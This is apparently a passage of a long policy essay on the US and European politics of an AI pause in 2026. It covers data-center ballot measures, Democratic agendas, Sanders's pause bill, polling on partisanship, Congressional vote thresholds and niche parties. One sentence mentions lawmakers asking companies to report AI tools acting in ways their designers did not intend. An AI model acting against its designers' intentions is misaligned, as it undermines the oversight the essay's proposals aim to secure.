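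On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. By subtraction, in the other 13 they rejected measures that would have helped data centers, such as advisory questions in some Illinois towns. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

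Counts of these votes vary because people count different things. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) counts towns as of the day after the election, and a town can vote on more than one measure. A total of 46 wins in 47 votes may include measures decided earlier in the year, which Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists separately. Redbud includes advisory questions, zoning referendums and agreements with developers as well as bans, so a win is not necessarily a ban on data centers.

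The towns that voted are also a poor sample of the country. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio and seven in Illinois, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and data centers usually reach a local ballot where somebody has already organized against one. Still, it is remarkable that opponents of data centers lost only one of the 41 contests, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

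Voters told reporters that they worried about power, water, land and noise. Mahoney described anger over utility bills and pollution, and traced it to campaigns that Black environmental organizers had run for years. People can hold these concerns without any view on superintelligence. A town that bans data centers may just send the developer, and frontier training, elsewhere, but the bans could matter to AI companies if enough places adopt them. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio prohibited data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which is far less than a large training site needs.

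Electricity prices make it difficult to separate AI from the cost of living, because a voter who blamed a data center for a higher bill was voting on both. Sherrod Brown used this connection in his Ohio Senate campaign, calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but support for a temporary ban on data centers was far higher than the share of the vote a Democrat can expect in Ohio, so many of the ban's supporters must have voted for Husted. Californians similarly approved the nuclear freeze in 1982 while electing a senator who opposed it. Researchers could estimate how many votes the issue moved by comparing places where a data center was proposed with similar places where none was.

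Some winners claimed a broader mandate. Senator Edward Markey, who had introduced the nuclear freeze in the House in 1982, said technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply paper for all the subpoenas they would receive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Chow also credited anger over data centers with helping Democrats in important races. The ballot measures are evidence that voters want limits on where companies build, but not that they sent Democrats to Washington to stop AI training.

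### The agenda for 2027

Within days of the election, Democrats began describing their plans for the majority. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, listed three main aims: protecting consumers from energy costs, requiring independent tests of advanced AI, and making clear when companies are liable for harm. The table compares these and other proposals with a pause.

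| Proposal | Main sponsors | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Protect consumers from data centers' energy costs | Chuck Schumer | None directly, though new data centers could become more expensive |
| Independent experts test leading models against safety standards | Lori Trahan | Could delay or change models, but does not stop training in general |
| Clearer liability for harm | Trahan | Gives companies a reason to be careful, but leaves the decision to them |
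| An independent agency to police AI developers | Abdul El-Sayed | Depends on the powers Congress gives it |
| Testimony from AI executives | Greg Casar, Markey | None directly |
| A pause and a superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders, Casar | Stops work above the bill's threshold |

Schumer expected to become Senate majority leader, so his decision to prioritize energy costs matters more than most statements on the list. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wanted to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". She had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, so she is unlikely to lead a campaign for a pause.

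AI also competed with other subjects for the party's limited time. House leaders put health care and Iran first. Democrats had good reason to start with health care, the issue on which they had their largest lead in Quinnipiac's polling, 24 points.

The new majority could still change the debate through hearings. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to explain their security practices and report cases in which AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend. The companies could ignore a letter from the minority more easily than a subpoena. If internal records revealed more incidents like the Hugging Face attack, legislators who now support testing might decide that testing isn't enough. But hearings could also satisfy the public's wish for action without stopping anything, as they often did in Meyer's account of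 how movements are absorbed.

Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, after the midterms, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial company Raymond James, considered the probability of legislation "much higher" than people expected, since a crisis could build support or Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. Trump still opposed mandatory rules and could veto a separate bill.

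State governments may act sooner. Trump can't veto state laws, and Bonatesta reported that Democrats would control a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. States have so far written rules on disclosure, discrimination and safety plans, and a state that tried to halt frontier training would risk driving companies out of the state.

### Sanders tries again

On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. As Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only a president can formally declare one, and no vote followed. Sanders's bill with Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. It will expire with the current Congress, and he plans to reintroduce it in January.

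Sanders will have more power by then, since he is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. As chair, he could question executives about job losses, which he also stressed in his speech. But the Commerce Committee held his earlier bill, and if the new version goes there too, much will depend on Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who has asked for independent testing.

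Gioino compares the December speech with Sanders's 2010 speech against extending tax cuts for the wealthy. Sanders spoke for more than eight and a half hours and became a national figure, but Congress still passed the tax deal. A similar result on AI would draw more attention to the pause without bringing it closer to becoming law.

Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might find more support. Recursive self-improvement was the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, and he thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The 1,171 employees also wrote about it in July. A Democrat could therefore defend a narrow ban by quoting the industry. The companies might still oppose the bill, because they increasingly use AI to do their own research and a strict ban would take that advantage away. Negotiators would have to decide how much AI help a researcher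 could have before the law applied.

### The four tests in December 2026

The Democrats had not become a partisan home for an AI pause by the end of 2026. Schumer promised action on energy costs, but neither he nor Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, backed a pause. Sanders and Casar sponsored their ban as individuals. In 1984 the party's platform and its presidential nominee had both supported the Freeze campaign's proposal. Supporters of an AI pause had no comparable commitment, though the party would not write its next presidential platform until 2028.

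Voters had not given Democrats clear credit for AI in general, and the September polls did not measure credit for a pause. But 76 percent of the party's supporters think AI is developing too quickly, so Democratic leaders have a potential audience. This makes failure on the second test easier to reverse than failure on the first, which depends on leaders who have already chosen other policies.

The other two tests can't yet be applied with much confidence. Congress has not voted on a pause, so Democrats have had no chance to vote together, and no industry group has spent heavily against a Democrat for sponsoring one. Sanders's likely chairmanship owes more to his seniority than to his position on AI, so it isn't evidence that the party protects members who champion a pause. A better test would be whether Democratic leaders help a less secure member who sponsors the new bill and then faces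 a well-funded opponent.

### Did the opening enlarge the movement?

The movement had more allies in December than in August, but not necessarily more members. An executive can call for pacing without joining PauseAI, and a town can block a data center without ever hearing from ControlAI. Measuring growth would require dated figures for the pause groups' members, donations and turnout before and after September 12, with separate counts for people who signed up once and those who stayed active.

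The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show organized concern among insiders, but the employees signed in July, before the executives spoke and the election took place, and they asked for less than PauseAI does. The data-center measures show people were willing to organize locally, though around a demand they could win without the pause groups' help.

If membership grew, the timing would help explain why. People who joined in the week of Amodei's essay were probably responding to the warnings, or to the attack and resignation that preceded them. A second rise after November 3 would fit the theory that people act when they think they can win. Trump's dismissal of the danger within two days of the essay complicates the comparison, because middle-class movements sometimes grow when a president shuts them out.

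Turnout at marches may be a misleading measure of support for a pause in 2027, as Meyer and Minkoff's civil rights data suggest, because supporters may lobby the new majority instead. If membership and donations held up while the marches shrank, supporters might have changed tactics. If volunteers moved to campaigns for testing and lower electricity bills and stopped asking for a halt, the Democrats would have absorbed part of the movement without adopting its demand.

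## Whether partisan polarization would help or hurt a pause

If the Democrats adopted the demand for an AI pause, its supporters would gain a party's backing but might lose many of the Republicans who now agree with them. People who want AI restrained disagree about how much to fear such polarization, in which supporters of opposing parties come to hold opposing positions on an issue.

### The case for a party fight

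A majority party decides which bills reach the floor. It also has donors, staff, and volunteers who will knock on doors for its whole program, including parts they have barely thought about. A movement of a few thousand people can't build any of this quickly.

Conflict between the parties also gives voters a reason to care about an issue. When everyone vaguely agrees, politicians can ignore it without losing their seats. AI was still a low priority for most voters in 2026, and Petrocik's theory suggests that it will remain one while neither party owns the issue.

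The political scientist Daniel Schlozman argues in *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015) that organized labor and the Christian right won lasting influence by supplying votes, money and volunteers that a party couldn't easily replace. The pause groups are much too small to offer that. Unions and churches could, but most want other things from AI policy.

Some people in AI safety would accept a move to the left. One commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the safety movement needed "a lot more wariness about power" and should therefore shift leftward. Greg Casar's call for Democrats to become "AI populists" rests on a similar judgment.

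The record of bipartisanship on AI also supports this side of the argument. Republicans and Democrats have agreed since 2023 that AI needs rules, but their joint bills on advanced models have stalled. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409 to 2, but it put very little burden on AI developers compared with the heavy burden of a pause.

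### The case against

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues for staying out of party politics. Its author thinks people already see AI safety as somewhat left-wing, and that Republican support will matter even if Republicans lose an election. The post recommends that safety organizations take no position on other subjects and make no endorsements, except perhaps over AI safety. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a contest of left against right almost inevitable and warns that it would leave the cause "in a lot of trouble", though its author has no interest in pretending to be conservative.

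Both writers worry that the other party's voters will reject a demand because of who makes it, which would give that party's politicians a reason to repeal whatever passes. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

A pause is more vulnerable than most policies to reversal by the next government. A road built under one government stays built under the next, but a company could resume training within days of a repeal. It might train faster than before, because chipmakers would have kept improving their products during the pause. A company that expected the next president to end the pause would also have good reason to keep its research teams together and wait. Foreign governments would also consider whether the pause was likely to last before stopping their own companies.

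A temporary pause could still be worth having if researchers used the time well, because they would keep what they learned even if a later government ended the pause. That argument supports a two-year pause better than a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### How far apart the parties are

The gap between the parties is huge when pollsters ask about leaders, and much smaller when they ask about companies or policies.

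The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job as president than Donald Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people, 24 percent, who thought the two would have done about the same. Because the question named Trump, the answers probably reflect feelings about him more than views on AI.

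Republicans and Democrats have recently diverged in their opinions of some technology companies. In 2024, the Axios Harris Poll, which scores the reputations of 100 well-known companies, found that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, Axios (2026) reported. Anthropic's gap was only one point, even though the company had infuriated the administration that year by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), so it has no earlier score for comparison.

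On policy, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that majorities of both parties favored strict government regulation in April 2025. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues add in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that party made no significant difference after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But ideology and party overlap so heavily in the United States that adjusting for one removes much of the other, which makes this result weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The unadjusted gap between the parties was 12 points.

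The partisan gap almost disappears on some proposals close to what campaigners want. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June and found Democrats and Republicans one point apart on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could show that they controlled it. Support is probably inflated, because the institute favors regulation and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. But that should affect both parties, and would not by itself hide a large gap.

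| Question | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | Annenberg, 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly | Massachusetts, 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Massachusetts, 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
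| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |

The table can't show a trend because the questions differ. People who answer "too little" are partly judging a government that Trump runs, which may explain why Republicans were slower to give that answer.

Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021, which makes its polling a better measure of change. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in June 2025. The Republican share fell nine points after 2023, to 50 percent. Republicans had been the more worried party under Biden, but Democrats narrowly passed them within months of Trump's return, so concern about AI within a party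 can evidently rise or fall fairly quickly.

The AI Policy Institute also asked about a policy close to a pause, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21, with the parties only five points apart. At the time of that survey, then, the appeal of a milder policy to both parties' voters was a bigger obstacle to a pause than Republican hostility.

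People answer questions about slowing AI differently when China is mentioned. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the American lead first (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

### Politicians have divided more than voters

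In 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Her article, *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, reports that nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent took the opposite view. Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. It also covered attitudes to AI as a whole, so a member classed as positive could still fear superintelligence.

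Democrats seemed less comfortable with their label than Republicans did. Their dislike of being called critical of AI makes the party unlikely to campaign on stopping it. After Mathur emailed members to check the labels, anxious press officers called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats ended up in another category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to clarify that its member was very positive about AI.

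*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) argued that Trump's order against state AI laws had clarified where each faction stood. Voters may divide along the same lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already lined up with people's politics, and warned that politicians could exploit the division. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, including bans on some systems, while optimists preferred retraining.

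Everyday experience with AI is a weaker source of partisan division. In early 2026, 30 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI often at work, but *The Politics of AI* finds that this difference disappears after controlling for education.

### What party cues do to opinion

A party cue is information about where a party or politician stands. Ordinary surveys can't show how strongly voters follow such cues. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that support for rules on what AI systems produce was strongest among Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany, which matches what their politicians say. But the politicians could be following the voters. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different information.

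For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition.

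| Statement | Change in support for intervention | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little incentive to make AI a bigger issue. Their title says that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the result most relevant to a pause campaign is that the pessimistic statement raised demand for action by nearly seven points without making people more or less willing to sign. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. The effect of a single message evidently doesn't last, but a party repeats its message for years.

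The invented politician had no party, so this experiment tested the effect of political talk, not of partisanship. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did use a party cue. In that study, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversation was 28 percent less persuasive for those who had first read that the chatbot was biased against their party. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The study concerned a chatbot's credibility, but Republicans might also be less persuaded by a scientist or campaigner they take for a Democrat.

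The closest test of what would happen if one party adopted a demand comes from trade policy. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on a hypothetical free trade agreement and varied which party supported it. People backed the agreement significantly less when their own party opposed it or when the rival party supported it. If people react the same way on AI, Republican voters would support a pause less once Democratic leaders endorsed it, and less still once Trump attacked it.

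AI may not work like trade, however, because preemption weakened some Republican-leaning voters' party loyalty in the Institute for Family Studies' experiment.

Participants in these experiments were not told which party wants a pause. Researchers could describe the temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill to four groups, presenting it as a proposal by Democrats, by Republicans, by both parties, or without naming a sponsor. If Republican participants supported it almost as much with Democratic sponsors as with none named, campaigners could worry less about polarization. Showing Trump's "hoax" remark to half of each group would show how much of any drop in support comes from his opposition.

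### What happened to climate change

Climate change was once a less partisan subject in the United States. In 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so. In January 2020, Pew found that 78 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans wanted climate change to be a top priority for the president and Congress.

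Politicians seem to have led much of this change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analyzed decades of American news coverage and found that climate messages from Democratic politicians were more common than messages from Republicans who doubted the science. They argue that Republican voters became skeptical partly in reaction to the Democrats. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, was the best-known climate advocate. His prominence raised interest in the subject and also led Republicans to see it as a Democratic issue.

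The Democrats eventually passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, in August 2022. No Republican in either house voted for it, and Vice President Harris had to break a tie in the Senate. Three years later, Republicans used the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to end many of its tax credits early, although much of the investment those credits encouraged had gone to Republican districts. The United States has also joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, depending on who was president.

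One party can pass a major law alone and the other can later undo much of it, but this doesn't always happen. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people stood to lose their health insurance. A pause would have no comparable group of beneficiaries. The companies it restrained would know what they had lost, but even if the pause worked, nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented.

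The comparison fits AI poorly in several ways:

- **Industry.** Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science. Several heads of AI companies say publicly that their products are dangerous, although other AI investors fund campaigns against strict rules.
- **Cost to voters.** Climate policy can change what people pay for fuel, cars and heating. A pause would take away future products, which people miss less than things they already have.
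- **Republican dissent.** Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley attack AI companies in terms that most progressives could accept. Climate activists have had few allies like them.
- **Time.** Opinion on climate took more than a decade to divide, and a country that adopts emissions cuts late still gets something from them. A pause adopted after companies had built an uncontrollable system would achieve nothing.

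With the shorter timetable, voters may have less time to divide along party lines, but campaigners would also have less time to repair the damage if they did.

### The votes in the next Congress

By the early hours of November 4, Democrats had won 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Later counts may have added a few seats, so the table gives the most Republican votes Democrats would need if all their own members voted yes.

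| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Does Trump have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | A committee majority | None | No |
| Passing a bill in the House alone | 218 of 435 | None | No |
| Ending debate on an ordinary Senate bill | 60 of 100 | 7 | Yes, for the bill to become law |
| Adding a rider to a must-pass bill | Same as the bill that carries it | Usually 7 senators | Yes |
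| Overriding a veto | 290 in the House, 67 in the Senate | 70 and 14 | No |
| Approving a treaty | 67 of 100 senators | 14 | Yes, since he would negotiate it |

Even the House vote is less safe than it looks. If every Republican opposed a pause, Democrats, with 220 seats, could lose only two of their own members. Eight California Democrats in the House had opposed even SB 1047, a much milder bill.

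Seven Republican senators might support mandatory testing, since John Thune and Ted Cruz spent part of 2026 negotiating a bill that would require it. It would be harder to find 14 willing to defy Trump on a pause, and two potential allies, Mike Rogers and Thom Tillis, will not be in the new Senate.

Riders are the most promising route to an AI law that Trump isn't enthusiastic about. Congress has to fund the government and normally passes a defense bill every year. A Democratic House could insist on an AI clause in one of these bills, and some Republicans would vote for it to get the rest of the bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it left legal protections for social media companies in place, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A clause requiring outside tests of any model the Pentagon buys could survive a veto in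 the same way. A national pause probably couldn't, because it would give Republicans a reason to reject the whole bill.

Budget reconciliation, which Republicans used in 2025, avoids the 60-vote threshold, but it wouldn't help much either. It might allow a tax on very large training runs but not a ban on them, and Trump could veto the tax.

Democrats can do a good deal alone short of passing a law. They can subpoena safety records, question executives under oath, hold a House vote that puts every member on record, and refuse to pass a bill that overrides state AI laws. In the Senate they can hold up Trump's nominees until an agency answers their questions.

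### Attention, a law and a lasting pause

A party fight is probably worth the risk as a way to get attention, because hearings need no Republican votes and reporters cover conflict. But Democrats might use the hearings to attack Trump and the billionaires around him, and Republican voters might then conclude that AI risk is a Democratic talking point. Inviting Hawley or Bannon to testify would make that outcome less likely.

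Passing a pause before January 2029 would require Republican votes and, almost certainly, either Trump changing his mind or Congress overriding his veto, so polarization would hurt. That could change afterward, because Democrats could pass a pause without Republican votes if they held the presidency and both houses of Congress and abolished the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Campaigners who doubt that enough Republicans will ever support a pause could reasonably work toward that, but it would mean waiting more than two years while companies keep training models.

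Keeping a pause in force is harder than passing one, because every president in office while it lasted would have to enforce it. The Senate's 60-vote rule would offer some protection if it still existed, because a repeal would also need 60 votes. If Democrats had abolished the rule to pass the pause, Republicans could get a repeal through the Senate with 51 votes, or with 50 and their vice president's.

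Support from both parties would help a pause but would not guarantee its enforcement. In April 2024 the House voted 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but Trump declined to enforce the law for most of 2025. A pause that depended only on the president could lapse in the same way, without a vote. Congress could let states or private citizens sue companies that broke the pause, which would give the courts a role whoever won the next election. A treaty with China approved by 67 senators would be harder to abandon than a promise from one president, but it would need votes from both parties.

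## Small parties in proportional systems as vehicles for AI restraint

Supporters of an AI pause in the United States have to win over one of two large parties. In countries with proportional representation, where a party's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the votes, they could start their own. Political scientists use the term "niche party" for a small party that competes mainly on one issue, or on a few issues outside the main economic divide. Niche parties focused on animals, file sharing and the environment have all won seats in Europe, and some have changed the law. Sweden got a party for an AI pause in 2026, but very few people voted for it.

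### Why American rules defeat small parties

Each member of the House of Representatives represents one district, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A party with 5 percent support in every district would win no seats. Its supporters know this, so many vote for whichever large party they dislike less. Ross Perot won 19 percent of the presidential vote in 1992 but no electoral votes. States also require new parties to collect signatures to get on the ballot, and a new party gets federal money for its presidential campaign only if it wins 5 percent of the vote.

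*The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* (Kuperman, 2025) argued for founding such a party. A commenter on a similar LessWrong post, *The case for a pro AI safety political party in the US*, objected that "almost none care ONLY about AI" and that a party has to take positions on everything else, adding that if enough people wanted such a party, politicians in the existing ones would have more than enough reason to adopt its program. The objection is convincing in a country where a new party has to come first in a district to win a seat. It is less convincing where less than 1 percent of the vote wins a seat, because a large party may not bother to compete for so few voters.

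American opponents of alcohol tried both methods. The Prohibition Party never won much more than 2 percent of the presidential vote. The Anti-Saloon League instead endorsed candidates of either party who would vote against alcohol, and in 1919 the states ratified a constitutional amendment banning the alcohol trade. The league had the support of thousands of Protestant churches, which the pause groups lack. Britain also elects one member per constituency, and ASVA's *Founding Statement* proposes a modest version of the league's method there. Voters sign a public pledge on AI safety, and anyone can see how many have signed in each constituency.

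### What a seat takes elsewhere

The Netherlands allocates the 150 seats in its lower house as if the country were a single district, so a party needs one 150th of the valid votes, or about 0.67 percent, to win a seat. Voters cast 10,571,990 valid votes in the election of October 29, 2025, so a seat took 70,480 votes.

Other elections have very different minimums:

| Election | Seats | Smallest share that won or could win a seat | Votes |
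|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lower house, 2025 | 150 | 0.67% | 70,480 |
| European Parliament, Dutch seats, 2024 | 31 | 3.2% | 201,039 |
| European Parliament, German seats, 2024 | 96 | 0.6% | about 230,000 |
| Swedish parliament, 2026 | 349 | 4% nationally, or 12% in one constituency | 270,698 for the national route |
| German parliament, 2025 | 630 | 5%, unless a party wins constituencies | about 2.5 million |

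Germany adopted its 5 percent threshold after the war to keep parliament from splintering. In 2025 a new left-wing party, the BSW, won almost 2.5 million votes but fell about 9,500 votes short and won no seats. A party that clears the threshold gets more than 30 seats at once, so German voters have to believe that a new party will make it before they risk a vote on it, whereas a Dutch party can start with one seat and grow.

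In elections to the European Parliament, small parties can win seats more easily in Germany than in the Netherlands, the reverse of national elections. Each EU member state chooses its own rules, but any threshold can be no higher than 5 percent. Germany's constitutional court struck down the thresholds for these elections, and several tiny parties have since won a seat each. The Netherlands has no separate threshold, but it has only 31 seats to fill, and the quota for a seat is just over 201,038 votes, according to the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2024). EU governments agreed in 2018 that the largest countries should exclude parties below 2 percent, but that change needs every member state's approval.

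Getting onto the ballot is fairly cheap in the Netherlands and Sweden. A new Dutch party collects a few hundred signatures and pays a deposit of €11,250, refunded if it wins three quarters of the votes needed for a seat. A new Swedish party only had to notify the election authority, Valmyndigheten, by August 14, 2026 and have its name approved, though it then had to get its own ballot papers to polling stations. By contrast, contesting all 650 British constituencies costs £325,000 in deposits, and a candidate who gets less than 5 percent of the vote loses the deposit.

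Public money helps parties that last beyond their first election. Germany pays parties that win as little as 0.5 percent of the national vote. In their first campaign, for the European Parliament in 1979, the Greens won 3.2 percent of the vote and no seats, but they received more than 4 million marks from the state. The money helped them found a national party the next year.

### How large parties respond to a niche party

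The political scientist Bonnie Meguid argued in *Competition Between Unequals* (2005) that a niche party's success depends heavily on its larger rivals, which can change how much voters think about the niche party's issue and which party they trust on it.

| Response of a large party | Attention to the issue | Issue ownership | Niche party's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the issue | Falls | Stays as it was | Falls |
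| Adopt the niche party's position | Rises | Moves to the large party | Falls |
| Oppose the niche party's position | Rises | Strengthens for the niche party | Rises |

A large party might therefore oppose a niche party to help it take votes from a rival. Meguid interpreted the French Socialists' loud attacks on the National Front in the 1980s this way, since the Front mostly threatened the center right. Her evidence, from green and radical right parties in Western Europe over about three decades, also suggested that adopting a niche party's issue works best early, before voters firmly associate the issue with that party.

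The British Greens are one of her examples of adoption. They won about 15 percent of the vote in the 1989 European election but no seats, because Britain then used single-member constituencies for European elections too. The Conservatives and Labour both began to talk much more about the environment, and in the 1992 general election the Greens got 0.5 percent. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since people cast protest votes more freely in European elections. Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi also cast doubt on how well adoption works, reporting in 2023 that large parties did not reduce the radical right's vote by moving toward its positions.

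Meguid was explaining votes, and a movement that wants a law may judge the same events differently. An AI party that disappeared because the Social Democrats had adopted a pause would have achieved its aim. But if the Social Democrats had adopted only mandatory testing, and that had satisfied the AI party's voters, the party would have been absorbed much as the Freeze was.

A niche party may influence policy without winning seats if a rival fears losing voters to it. The UK Independence Party won 3 percent of the vote and no seats in 2010. In January 2013, when it was rising in the polls and attracting Conservative voters, Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the European Union. Many of his own members of parliament also wanted one, so the party's rise was not the only reason for his promise.

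Where no party has a majority, a few seats can also give a small party leverage. DutchNews.nl's *Electoral council confirms results, D66 wins by almost 30,000* (2025) reported that the two largest Dutch parties won only 26 seats each. D66, the VVD and the CDA formed a minority cabinet in early 2026 with 66 seats, ten short of a majority, so they needed votes from other parties. A party with one seat could offer its vote on the budget in return for a concession on AI, although the cabinet would still need nine more votes.

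### Animals, file sharing and missiles

Three niche parties give some idea of how an AI party might fare.

| Party | First national election | First seats | Best national result | Latest national result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Party for the Animals | 0.5% (2003) | 1.8% (2006) | 3.8% (2021) | 2.1% (2025) |
| Swedish Pirate Party | 0.6% (2006) | 7.1% (European Parliament, 2009) | 0.7% (2010) | 0.1% (2026) |
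| German Greens | 1.5% (1980) | 5.6% (1983) | 14.8% (2021) | 11.6% (2025) |

The Party for the Animals is the most encouraging of these parties. It entered the lower house in 2006 with two seats, helped by famous novelists who ran at the bottom of its candidate list. In 2011 its leader, Marianne Thieme, got a bill to ban slaughter without stunning through the house by 116 votes to 30. The senate rejected it the next year, largely over religious freedom. Two members out of 150 could win a large majority for their own bill, but they couldn't hold that majority together once Jewish and Muslim organizations had mobilized against the ban. An AI party should expect at least as much resistance from companies.

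The party has lasted for two decades because it has more than a program. Many of its voters already live by its ideas, for example in what they eat. It has members, and it contests municipal, provincial and even water board elections, where it can always raise animal issues. It also has a second issue, the environment. Even so, it wins 2 or 3 percent of the vote and has never joined a government.

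The Swedish Pirates grew much faster. In April 2009 a court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and the party's membership roughly tripled within weeks. Seven weeks after the verdict the party won a seat in the European Parliament, and it later gained another. In 2012 the parliament rejected ACTA, an international agreement on counterfeiting and copyright that the Pirates had fought, by 478 votes to 39. Street protests across Europe contributed more to this result than the party's two members in a parliament of about 750. By then Swedish voters had largely lost interest in the party, and in 2019 the parliament passed a copyright law that Pirates opposed. The Czech Pirates lasted longer. They added open government and fighting corruption to their program, and won 10.8 percent of the vote in 2017.

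The German Greens grew out of local campaigns against nuclear power stations and then out of the movement against NATO's new missiles, which brought about 300,000 people to Bonn in October 1981. They won seats in Bremen's state parliament before they had a national party. When they entered the national parliament in March 1983, the missiles were their most urgent cause. The Social Democrats, now in opposition, also turned against the missiles, but parliament approved them that November by 286 votes to 226. The Greens succeeded on nuclear power by joining a government in 1998 and agreeing a phase-out with the power companies in 2000. The last reactors closed in 2023, 43 years after the party's founding, which is longer than most people who want an AI pause think they have.

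An AI party would start with less than any of these had. Town councils can't pause frontier training, so its local candidates would probably have to campaign on data centers. Wanting a pause doesn't shape anyone's daily life the way vegetarianism can. A second issue kept the Party for the Animals and the Czech Pirates going, but some American campaigners say AI safety must avoid taking one on. Jobs may be the most natural second issue. A reader of Kuperman's essay thought politics would become a powerful route if people worried about losing work to AI before anyone built a system capable of taking over.

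### Who has asked for a pause

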